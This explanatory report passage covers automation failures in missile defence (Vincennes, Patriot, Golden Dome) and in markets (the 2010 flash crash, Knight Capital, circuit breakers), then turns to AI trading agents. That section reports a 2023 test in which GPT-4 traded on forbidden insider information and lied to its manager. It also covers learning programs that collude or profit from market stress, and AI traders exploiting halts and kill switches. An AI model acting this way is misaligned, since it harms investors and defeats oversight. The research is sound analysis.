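On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *USS Vincennes* mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy preferred to rely on sailors' judgement over the ship's Aegis combat system, and several people normally took part in identifying a target. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The crew were fighting Iranian boats and had been warned of an attack that weekend.

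The Patriot shootings came mainly from too much trust in automation, and the *Vincennes* disaster mainly from people misreading the computer's output. An order to trust the computer more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot shootings more likely. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both cases to a deeper cause, poor contact between the software's developers and its users. The *Vincennes* case gives this view some support, because the ship's main displays did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Sailors had to compare successive altitude readings in the middle of a battle.

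Holding fire can also lead to deaths. On 28 January 2024, a drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. The base fired no interceptor, and the attack killed three soldiers.

### Experiments on automation bias

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested whether future officers accept a machine's advice too readily. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

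The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases, compared with 11.6% for the public. The rates in the paper's summary tables are higher, at 14% and 23%, but the ratio is similar. Cadets responded about equally to AI and human advice. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% otherwise, while this description made almost no difference to the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials.

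Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their training. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the public had more reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and no lives were at stake in either survey.

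The cadets' response to the label is not entirely reassuring either. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. An officer who had learned to rely on certification could be misled in the same way if a certified system faced an attack unlike anything in its tests.

Better software can make people less watchful. The paper cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 identifications and its operators catch half of them. A better system makes only 100 errors, but its operators have become so inattentive that they catch only five. The better system still causes far less harm, because 95 errors go uncaught instead of 500. But if an enemy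 then found a way to cause errors deliberately, the operators would catch very few of them.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is a planned American missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. It would use sensors and interceptors in orbit, on land and at sea. Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that existing American homeland defences can handle only a North Korean or Iranian attack, and that cheaper rockets and better AI have made a broader shield feasible. Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* calls the project expensive, ineffective and destabilising.

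The first version of Golden Dome will be much smaller than the one Trump ordered. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the stage due by 2028 would protect against an attack by a "rogue nation" or one aimed at killing America's leaders. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests it could consist mostly of existing defences with some additions. The full system should follow by 2035. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports Guetlein's cost estimate of about $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system fully meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. In November, Senate appropriators cut the request for the 2027 financial year from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion.

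The software that connects sensors to interceptors is central to the plan. In January, Guetlein named a basic command-and-control system as one of his top two priorities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. The Austrian report *SpaceX scheidet bei Software-Auftrag für Raketenabwehr aus* (trend.at, 2026), based on Bloomberg's reporting, says that the Pentagon dropped SpaceX and two other companies from work on control software for armed satellites because they had not done well enough at the programme's first milestone.

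On 14 September, Guetlein said that in peacetime the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop", with a person approving each action. As the threat accelerates, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, object that this does not specify who controls the level of automation. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which targets the system may then engage by itself, and what happens if an enemy learns how to change the level of automation. They want the programme to succeed, so their criticism is harder to dismiss as opposition to missile defence.

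The case for automation is stronger in a crisis, when an alarm is more likely to be real and a slow response could be fatal. But a mistaken shot is also more dangerous then, because the other side is watching for the start of a war. An enemy might also stage a false threat to push the system into automatic mode, then exploit a weakness in it.

Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend writing the rules in advance and practising them. Their example is Israel's civil warning system, which can alert people within seconds without human approval because officials wrote its rules beforehand and have rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The comparison has limits, since an unnecessary siren does far less harm than an unnecessary interceptor. Gopalaswamy and Dant also found no Golden Dome contract that pays for such rules or for a way to test them. The rules may exist in secret, but the public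 can't yet tell who would decide how much the system does without human approval.

### Whether anyone can test such a system

The computer scientist David Parnas raised this problem in 1985, when President Reagan was planning a similar shield called the Strategic Defense Initiative. Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the project on computing and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He argued that designers could not know the characteristics of future weapons and decoys, and that the system would have to keep working while an enemy destroyed parts of it. Large programs become reliable only after people have used them and fixed the faults they find. This program would first face realistic conditions in a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could fix the software. He also did not expect the AI of his day to help, because its rules of thumb behaved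 unpredictably.

The panel Parnas had left replied that the software was feasible if designers gave up tight central control. Loosely connected battle stations could each defend against part of an attack, which would limit the damage from losing one. Engineers could also test one station at a time, which would make faults easier to find. But stations running the same program would share its mistakes, and they would waste interceptors if they did not coordinate. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, largely sided with Parnas. It warned of a significant chance that such a system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

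A fault in Patriot shows what Parnas meant. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, but stored one tenth as a slightly inaccurate binary number. Each count was wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million counts, the clock was off by a third of a second. An Iraqi Scud missile travels more than 500 metres in that time. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia looked for a Scud in the wrong place and did not fire. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* adds that specialists had already written a correction but gave it low priority, because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

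Missile defence has been tested more thoroughly since 1985. Patriot, Aegis and Iron Dome have had decades of real use, and engineers can now simulate millions of attacks. However, experience with rockets and small salvoes doesn't cover a massive attack with unfamiliar decoys, and a simulation contains only what its designers thought of. To show with 95% confidence that a system works at least 99% of the time, engineers would need 299 independent, realistic tests without a single failure, and nobody can stage that many realistic nuclear attacks.

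Parnas's argument is strongest against a promise of near-perfect protection. A system that stopped most of a small attack could be worth having even if nobody could prove how well it worked. The argument matters more for human control, because a fault that appears only in a real attack might make the system fire at the wrong object as easily as miss an incoming missile.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

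The main American rule is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the current version in January 2023, and Kahn and colleagues still cited it as national policy in their cadet study in May 2026. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this if there is an urgent military need.

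The directive exempts some defensive weapons from these reviews. A system can qualify if people supervise it and it protects a manned base or vehicle from attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot and Aegis fit this description. Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would probably need a full review, because defending a whole country from orbit does not obviously count as local defence.

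ARI wants the government to certify such systems before it awards contracts, because the conditions for meaningful human oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. For Golden Dome this is a stronger safeguard than a general promise of human judgement, because an operator with two minutes to act can exercise only the control that the design allows.

### What an AI in charge of interceptors could do

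An AI that controlled interceptors could shoot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft, as people and simpler machines already have. It could waste interceptors on decoys, or hold fire during a real attack. Holding fire might be the hardest of these faults to detect in advance, because a system that wrongly ignores a certain kind of missile looks normal until one arrives.

An AI that controlled missile defences could destroy satellites. In February 2008 an American warship used a modified Aegis interceptor to destroy a failing American spy satellite, and interceptors based in orbit could threaten many more. Striking a Russian or Chinese early-warning satellite would be especially dangerous because it could look like preparation for a nuclear attack.

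Interceptors designed to hit rising missiles could also hit a rocket carrying a satellite, since it too rises on a hot plume. Russia and China together launched more than 80 rockets into orbit in 2024. If the interceptors fired automatically, one error could destroy a rival's rocket over the rival's own territory. According to El Cronista, a Congressional Research Service report of 4 November 2026 raised the question of how the two countries might respond to Golden Dome. Their response may depend partly on whether they believe people would still control the system.

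Controlling American interceptors would not let an AI launch nuclear weapons. These interceptors carry no nuclear warheads, and nuclear forces act on authenticated orders from a separate chain of command. Russia is a partial exception because it built the interceptors around Moscow to carry nuclear warheads, though for use against incoming missiles. Interceptors are also limited in number and poorly suited to attacking targets on the ground, so an AI could not use them to hold a country by force.

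A missile defence AI that doesn't control nuclear weapons could still make a mistake that leads people to use them. If the AI mistakenly destroyed a Russian warning satellite with an American interceptor during a crisis, American officers might switch the system off within minutes. Russian leaders would then have to decide, without that satellite, whether to believe that its destruction was an accident.

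## How automated trading can crash a market

Trading programs buy and sell every day without a person approving each order, so markets have a much longer public record of automated failures than missile defence has. The programs in the best-known failures followed rules that people had written, and none was advanced AI.

### The order book

A modern exchange is mainly a computer that keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, called the order book. A limit order states the worst price a trader will accept and stays in the book until someone trades with it or the trader cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price far, so it depends on how many orders are waiting near the current price.

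Suppose a share last traded at $10 and these buy orders are waiting.

| Price offered | Shares wanted on a normal day | Shares wanted after half the orders disappear |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 500 | 250 |
| $9.90 | 300 | 150 |
| $9.50 | 200 | 100 |
| $8.00 | 1,000 | 500 |

On a normal day, a market order to sell 1,000 shares uses up the buy orders in the first three rows, and the price falls 5% to $9.50. After half the buy orders disappear, the same sale reaches the bottom row and the price falls 20% to $8, even though the company is worth no less than before.

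Market-making programs supply much of this liquidity. They offer to buy and sell at the same time, and earn the small difference between the two prices. They avoid holding large amounts, so they may withdraw when prices move sharply. Execution programs split an investor's large order into many small ones. Arbitrage programs buy an asset where its price is lower and sell it where its price is higher, which keeps prices in different markets aligned but can also spread a price fall from one market to another. High-frequency traders do some of these things within thousandths of a second.

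### How selling causes more selling

A fall in price can trigger sales. Many investors place stop-loss orders, which become market orders once the price drops to a chosen level. In 1987 many large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) as prices fell. Kyle and Obizhaeva list these sales among very large sales that accompanied crashes. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American companies lost nearly 23%.

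If each 1% fall triggers sales that push the price down by a further g%, an initial fall of 1% grows to

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g) per cent

The total fall is 2% when g is 0.5 and 10% when g is 0.9. When g is 1 or more, each round of selling is at least as large as the one before, and prices keep falling until buyers return or trading halts.

The value of g depends on the order book as well as the sellers. Suppose a 1% fall triggers $200 million of sales, and it takes $400 million to push the price down 1%. Then g is 0.5. If half the buy orders disappear, $200 million is enough to push the price down 1%, and g rises to 1. A market can therefore become unstable even if the sellers follow the same rules.

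Faster programs don't change the total fall in this formula, but they leave people much less time to intervene. When g is 0.9, prices fall by 9 of the eventual 10 points in the first 22 rounds. Those rounds take more than three and a half hours if investors sell by telephone and each round lasts ten minutes, but only 22 seconds if programs complete a round every second.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

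A flash crash is a very steep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes. On 6 May 2010, American shares were already falling, partly because of the Greek debt crisis, when one investor began an unusually large sale of E-minis, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what followed in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010).

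| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, and buyers become scarce |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level early that day, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, prices steady and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
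| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the fall |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Under this rule, if volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, the program increases its sales from 900 to 4,500 a minute, even when hardly anyone wants to keep what it sells. Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-frequency traders were largely passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In its only other sale of at least this size in the previous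 12 months, the company had used people and programs that took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

The exchange's computer paused trading automatically, as it does when a chain of stop-loss orders would push the E-mini more than 6 index points, then a little over half of 1%. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price. CME Group, which runs the exchange, also puts the day's low at 2:45:28. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, though we can't be certain that prices would have kept falling without it. The pause did not need the cooperation of any trading program, because a program cannot trade while the exchange is not matching orders.

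The pause applied only to futures, so it did not protect shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop after extreme price moves so that staff could check what was happening. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped at once, most of the buyers disappeared. Some market orders were then filled at "stub quotes", bids as low as one cent that market makers had posted only to satisfy a rule. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded for a cent. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous.

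### What later research found

When the official report came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010). He rejected blaming only the fund company or only the high-frequency traders, though the report made it easy to blame either.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts among more than 15,000. These 16 made about a third of all trades by volume but never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Even with the slower market makers included, the total stayed below 6,000, so the two groups could not absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts.

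The high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on earlier days, while the market makers' behaviour changed. This counts against the theory that the fast programs suddenly malfunctioned, but they may still have done harm. They normally bought as prices rose and sold as prices fell, and shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts while prices dropped further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it. A trading rule that is safe in a deep market can be dangerous in a thin one, so testing a program on ordinary days would not have revealed the problem.

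In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen put more emphasis on the links between markets. They present "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage between markets broke down before prices collapsed. The seller then had to rely on buyers in the E-mini alone. When the price gap was widest, someone could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were offering for a fund that follows the same index. Yueshen estimates in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge) that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the sale.

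This partly conflicts with the official account, in which arbitrage spread the selling from futures to shares. Both accounts could be right about different minutes of the crash, since arbitrage may have spread the first selling to shares and then failed when prices moved too fast. The fund company also sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were recovering, which suggests that the size of its order alone was not enough to cause the crash.

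Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders while intending to cancel them. His program added to the apparent selling pressure that day, but he switched it off about five minutes before prices reached their low. Yueshen still considers the true cause unknown. The most plausible explanation is that a very large sale was made regardless of price when traders were nervous and buyers were few, and that ordinary trading programs then made each other's problems worse.

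### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it could not stop its own program in time. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) attributes the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The old code had included a counter that stopped it when a customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 it began installing new code on eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had formerly activated the old code. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

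When trading opened, that server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss came to about $10 million for each of those minutes.

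Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails that identified the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as trading began. The account holding that position had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

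The technical team looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old code there too, and the losses grew faster.

People lost control of Knight's program because they did not know which part had failed and had no procedure for disconnecting it before investigating. Disconnecting it would have limited the loss even if nobody understood the fault. Such a procedure is at least as important for AI models, whose workings are much harder to inspect than a forgotten piece of code. The case is no evidence that an AI would hide its actions or resist being switched off, because Knight's program did neither.

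Knight had also responded too narrowly to an earlier accident. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. One of its trading groups already used the missing safeguard, with strategies that shut down automatically when losses reached a limit.

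Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to bear most of its losses. After 2010, regulators had narrowed the conditions for cancelling trades so that people would know which trades would stand. Knight also paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called the agency's first case under a market access rule.

### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move by a set amount. The United States introduced market-wide breakers after the 1987 crash, but they did not halt trading on 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% needed to trigger them, and even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading so late in the afternoon.

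Two weeks later Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, told the Senate that regulators were working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares. The first version paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands, which also prevent trades outside a permitted range, have since replaced it. The main American rules now work as follows.

| Trigger | What happens |
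|---|---|
| S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| S&P 500 falls 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading stops for the day |
| A large company's share stays at the edge of its price band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |

The price band for most large companies' shares is 5% above and below the average price over the last five minutes, and wider near the close. A market order can no longer push such a share to one cent within seconds, as happened in 2010.

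But halts can spread confusion. On 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in China, American shares opened sharply lower. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds that trade like shares. Market makers need the prices of an ETF's holdings to value the ETF, and they often trade those holdings to reduce their own risk. With many shares halted or not yet open, they could do neither reliably. One large ETF tracking the S&P 500 fell about 26%, while another tracking the same index fell about 8%.

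Such a difference can't reflect news about the companies, because both funds held almost the same shares. Trading in some ETFs also resumed, then stopped again when the price hit a band. Exchanges have since allowed more time and a wider range of prices for restarting trading when buyers and sellers are far apart.

China fared worse the following January. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January 2016, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached both limits. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes, and the loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

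Investors who expect the market to close have a reason to sell before it does, and their selling can bring the closure nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. The two Chinese limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the pause could reasonably fear being unable to sell. But investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Two days are too few to separate these causes, though the speed of the second fall on 7 January is hard to explain without the rule.

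The American limits are further apart and have a better record. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, triggering a pause in trading each time, but it never reached the 13% limit. Prices still fell a long way that month, because a pause cannot change bad news. A pause gives people time to assess the news and enter new orders, which helps most when prices fall because of a temporary shortage of buyers.

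### Pre-trade checks and kill switches

A price rule would not have stopped most of Knight's unwanted trades. Of the 154 stocks affected, the SEC identified 37 in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight did more than half of the trading. A check on Knight's own orders could have caught the error much sooner, for example by comparing how many shares Knight was buying with how many its customers had ordered.

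The SEC already required such checks when Knight's program failed. Its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, makes brokers block orders that are clearly erroneous or would exceed limits on credit and capital. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but had not considered what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned.

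A more recent error shows why it matters whether a check blocks an order or only warns the trader. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a sale of $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion. The trader overrode a pop-up warning, and the remaining $189 billion went to an execution program. British regulators found that he could dismiss the warning without scrolling through all of it. The program sold $1.4 billion, briefly pushing down share prices in several countries, before he cancelled the order. It was designed to sell gradually over the day, which helped limit the damage.

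A kill switch stops an automated system immediately. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. American exchanges offer similar tools, while the SEC's rule focuses on blocking bad orders before they reach the market.

Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. If Knight had used a kill switch after ten minutes, it would still have had to sell the shares it bought by mistake. Stopping many firms' programs at once can also remove the buyers that a falling market needs, as it did in 2010. A kill switch is therefore a good defence for a firm against its own faulty program, but a market-wide crash calls for a trading pause that applies to everyone.

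Both safeguards are easier to use on a program that follows fixed rules. Knight's program could not look for another way into the market after losing its connection, or learn to trade just inside a price band. The section "What AI agents add to the risk in markets" discusses whether those limits also hold for systems that learn.

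## What AI agents add to the risk in markets

Trading firms have relied on automated programs for decades, but few seem to let AI agents trade for them yet. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* also lists help with coding and surveillance among firms' uses of AI. The Bank considers it difficult for a firm to anticipate what a trading agent will do and set limits on it while market conditions keep changing. But it thinks firms may rely on AI more directly if AI starts to beat older models in tests.

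*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a European Central Bank research bulletin by Kartik Anand and colleagues, cites a much higher estimate, that algorithms using machine learning account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Estimates for all automated trading are about as high, so this one probably includes many programs that follow fixed rules. A program can also use machine learning for one narrow job, such as predicting the next price change, without being an agent that plans its own actions.

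Most of the evidence about how AI agents behave in markets comes from simulations.

### Agents that react alike

Investors herd when many of them buy or sell the same thing at the same time. People have always done this, but AI could make it worse if many firms used the same few models.

Suppose 100 funds each sell on 5% of days. If they decide independently, about five of them sell on a typical day, and 20 or more would sell on the same day about once in ten million days. If all 100 use one model that reacts to news in the same way, they all sell together on one day in 20. Each fund still sells as often as before, so an inspector who checked the funds one at a time would find nothing unusual.

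The risk from programs that read the news has already appeared on a small scale. On 23 April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. American share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered once the report proved false. Many observers blamed programs that traded on headlines.

Firms that share a model won't necessarily herd, because they give it different instructions and hold different assets. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is studying how much this matters with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. Researchers compare them with managers that follow simple rules to learn how the models interpret information and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project began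 only in June 2026, and the BIS's announcement that month gave its aims but no results.

### Collusion without an agreement

Economists often study learning traders with a method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate of what each action pays, and updates it after every result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result counts. The full method also includes rewards that an action makes possible later.

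In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put several such programs in a simulated market. Each had private information about an asset's value and could profit from it until the price reflected that information. If they all traded heavily, this would happen quickly and leave little profit for anyone. The programs learned to trade cautiously and share a larger profit, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate.

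One way they did this was by punishing each other. Suppose two traders earn $10 each per round when both are cautious, and $6 each when both trade heavily. A trader who suddenly trades heavily against a cautious rival earns $14. The rival notices that the price has moved too far and trades heavily for the next two rounds. The first trader gains $4 in the first round but loses $8 over the next two, so it does better to stay cautious.

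When other people's trading made prices too noisy for this, the programs could still end up colluding through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". After a few unlucky losses on heavy trades, they learned to avoid such trades and didn't try them again often enough to correct the mistake.

Other investors would lose money to such traders, and prices would reflect new information more slowly. Regulators would also find the collusion hard to prosecute, because they normally look for an agreement and there wouldn't be one. However, such programs typically need very many rounds under unchanging conditions to learn these strategies. Real markets change and include competitors who have learned in other ways.

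### Two kinds of AI in a run on a fund

Anand and colleagues found that Q-learning programs can also coordinate on a choice that hurts all of them. In the ECB experiment, several AI investors held shares in the same fund, and each decided separately whether to cash them in. The fund could fail because the economy was weak or because too many investors cashed in. All the Q-learning investors cashed in, even when the economy was so strong that they had no good reason to.

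Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will afterwards avoid cold ones too. Suppose leaving always pays $1, while staying pays $1.50 in 80% of cases and nothing in the rest, or $1.20 on average. A program starts with the correct estimate of $1.20 for staying, and α is 0.5. After one failure, its estimate falls to 1.20 + 0.5 × (0 − 1.20) = $0.60. The program now leaves, and unless it experiments, it gets no new results from staying that could correct the estimate. If good luck makes the estimate too high instead, the program keeps staying and later results correct it.

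The researchers then ran the experiment with language models, which never left when the economy was strong. When it was middling, their choices were unpredictable. In that range, it makes sense to stay if everyone else stays and to leave if everyone else leaves. Some models stayed and others left, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Their chains of thought showed different predictions about what the others would do. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, their predictions became more similar and they acted alike. The Q-learning investors did not respond to this information.

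Copies of one model did not all do the same thing, which is some evidence against the simplest fear about herding. But the evidence comes from one simplified game, and acting alike is safe only if everyone stays. The language models also did not learn from their gains and losses in the game. A firm might well use reinforcement learning to train a trading agent on profits, and the agent could then behave in some of the same ways as the Q-learning programs.

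### Profits the owner did not want

A program rewarded for profit may make money in a way its owner would not have approved. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and then act to make stress more likely.

The thin order book in the previous section shows how this could pay. A program that sells 1,000 shares there pushes the price from $10 to $8. It receives $8,935 for shares that were worth $10,000, a loss of $1,065. Suppose it also holds contracts on 10,000 shares that pay the amount by which the price has fallen. These bring in $20,000, so the program makes $18,935 overall. On a normal day the same sale would push the price only to $9.50, and the program would make $4,870. Training on profit would therefore reward it most for selling when buyers are scarcest. A person who did this deliberately would be guilty of market manipulation,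 but a program could discover the strategy by trial and error and leave no evidence of intent.

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier gives a less dramatic example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for a meeting of central bankers in August. Suppose a firm trains a program on decades in which interest rates fell and long-term bonds did well. The program may in effect learn to hold long-term bonds, and it will keep holding them when rates rise. This is goal misgeneralisation, as in the earlier example of the keys.

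Brunnermeier also warns that a program can satisfy a risk limit while taking enormous risks. A common limit is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on no more than, say, 1% of days. Suppose a strategy gains $1 million on 99.5% of days and loses $300 million on the others. It loses about half a million dollars a day on average, yet this measure shows no loss. A 200-day record has a 37% chance of containing no bad days, so a program that picked strategies by their record could easily choose this one.

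In 2023 Apollo Research tested whether a language model would break a trading rule it had been given. GPT-4 managed trades at an invented firm that was under pressure to perform, and a colleague told it about an unannounced merger. Trading on such information was forbidden, and the model's reasoning noted this. In most runs it bought the shares anyway, and then usually gave its manager a false reason. It did so less often when the researchers reduced the pressure. Economists at the Bank of Italy ran a related test in 2024. Models played the head of a financial firm that could pay its debts with customers' money. Some models were much more likely to do this than others, and their choices varied with the expected profit and the strictness of regulation.

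These models are long out of date, and both stories made the temptation obvious, as the blackmail scenario did. The tests show that a model may treat a law as one consideration among several, but they don't show how often a trading agent would break one in ordinary work. In markets, brokers and exchanges record every order, so investigators can establish what an agent did without relying on the agent's own report, though its reasons may remain unclear.

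### Whether halts would still work

Brunnermeier mainly argues that people may be unable to understand how AI traders make decisions, while AI traders learn to predict people rather well. He calls this "asymmetric understanding". AI models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but nobody can work out a model's trading strategy by inspecting its weights. His example is a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

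He expects this to weaken markets when prices fall sharply. Some people normally buy then because they think the price has fallen too far. If they can't tell why it fell, they have less reason to think so, and sellers find fewer buyers.

Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped to contain flash crashes by giving people time to understand what is happening. But he thinks circuit breakers and kill switches would be "partly an illusion" against such traders. A halt follows a published rule, which a capable trader can exploit. Suppose a program has already sold all it wanted of a share, and the price is close to the level at which trading stops. The program could sell a little more to trigger the halt, trap rivals who still need to sell, and buy from them cheaply when trading resumes.

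This is a real weakness, but "illusion" overstates it. The halt would still stop the program from trading, as the pause did in 2010, whether or not anyone understood its strategy. Regulators could make halts harder to exploit by setting the exact trigger at random within published limits. Brunnermeier recommends this kind of randomness for central banks.

His objection to kill switches is stronger. Switching off all the programs would remove buyers, as in 2010, and also interrupt trades halfway. A fund that had bought shares but not yet sold futures to protect itself would be left exposed to a fall in the share price. If markets came to depend on AI traders, regulators might not dare to use the switch, because people could no longer take over the work.

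Brunnermeier therefore wants a separate market for slow, simple orders, which would keep people in practice at trading and give them something to fall back on if the AI-dominated market failed. But each market would have fewer orders. Splitting the previous section's normal order book in half produces the thin one, in which a large sale moves the price much further. Arbitrage programs could restore some of the lost liquidity, but they could also spread a crash from one market to the other. It would also be hard to keep AI out of the separate market, since a person could type in whatever an AI model recommended.

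He is doubtful about requiring human approval for large trades. People who have to approve too many trades stop checking them. If a trade cannot be explained, they can only approve it without understanding it, which gives the courts someone to hold responsible but does not restore control.

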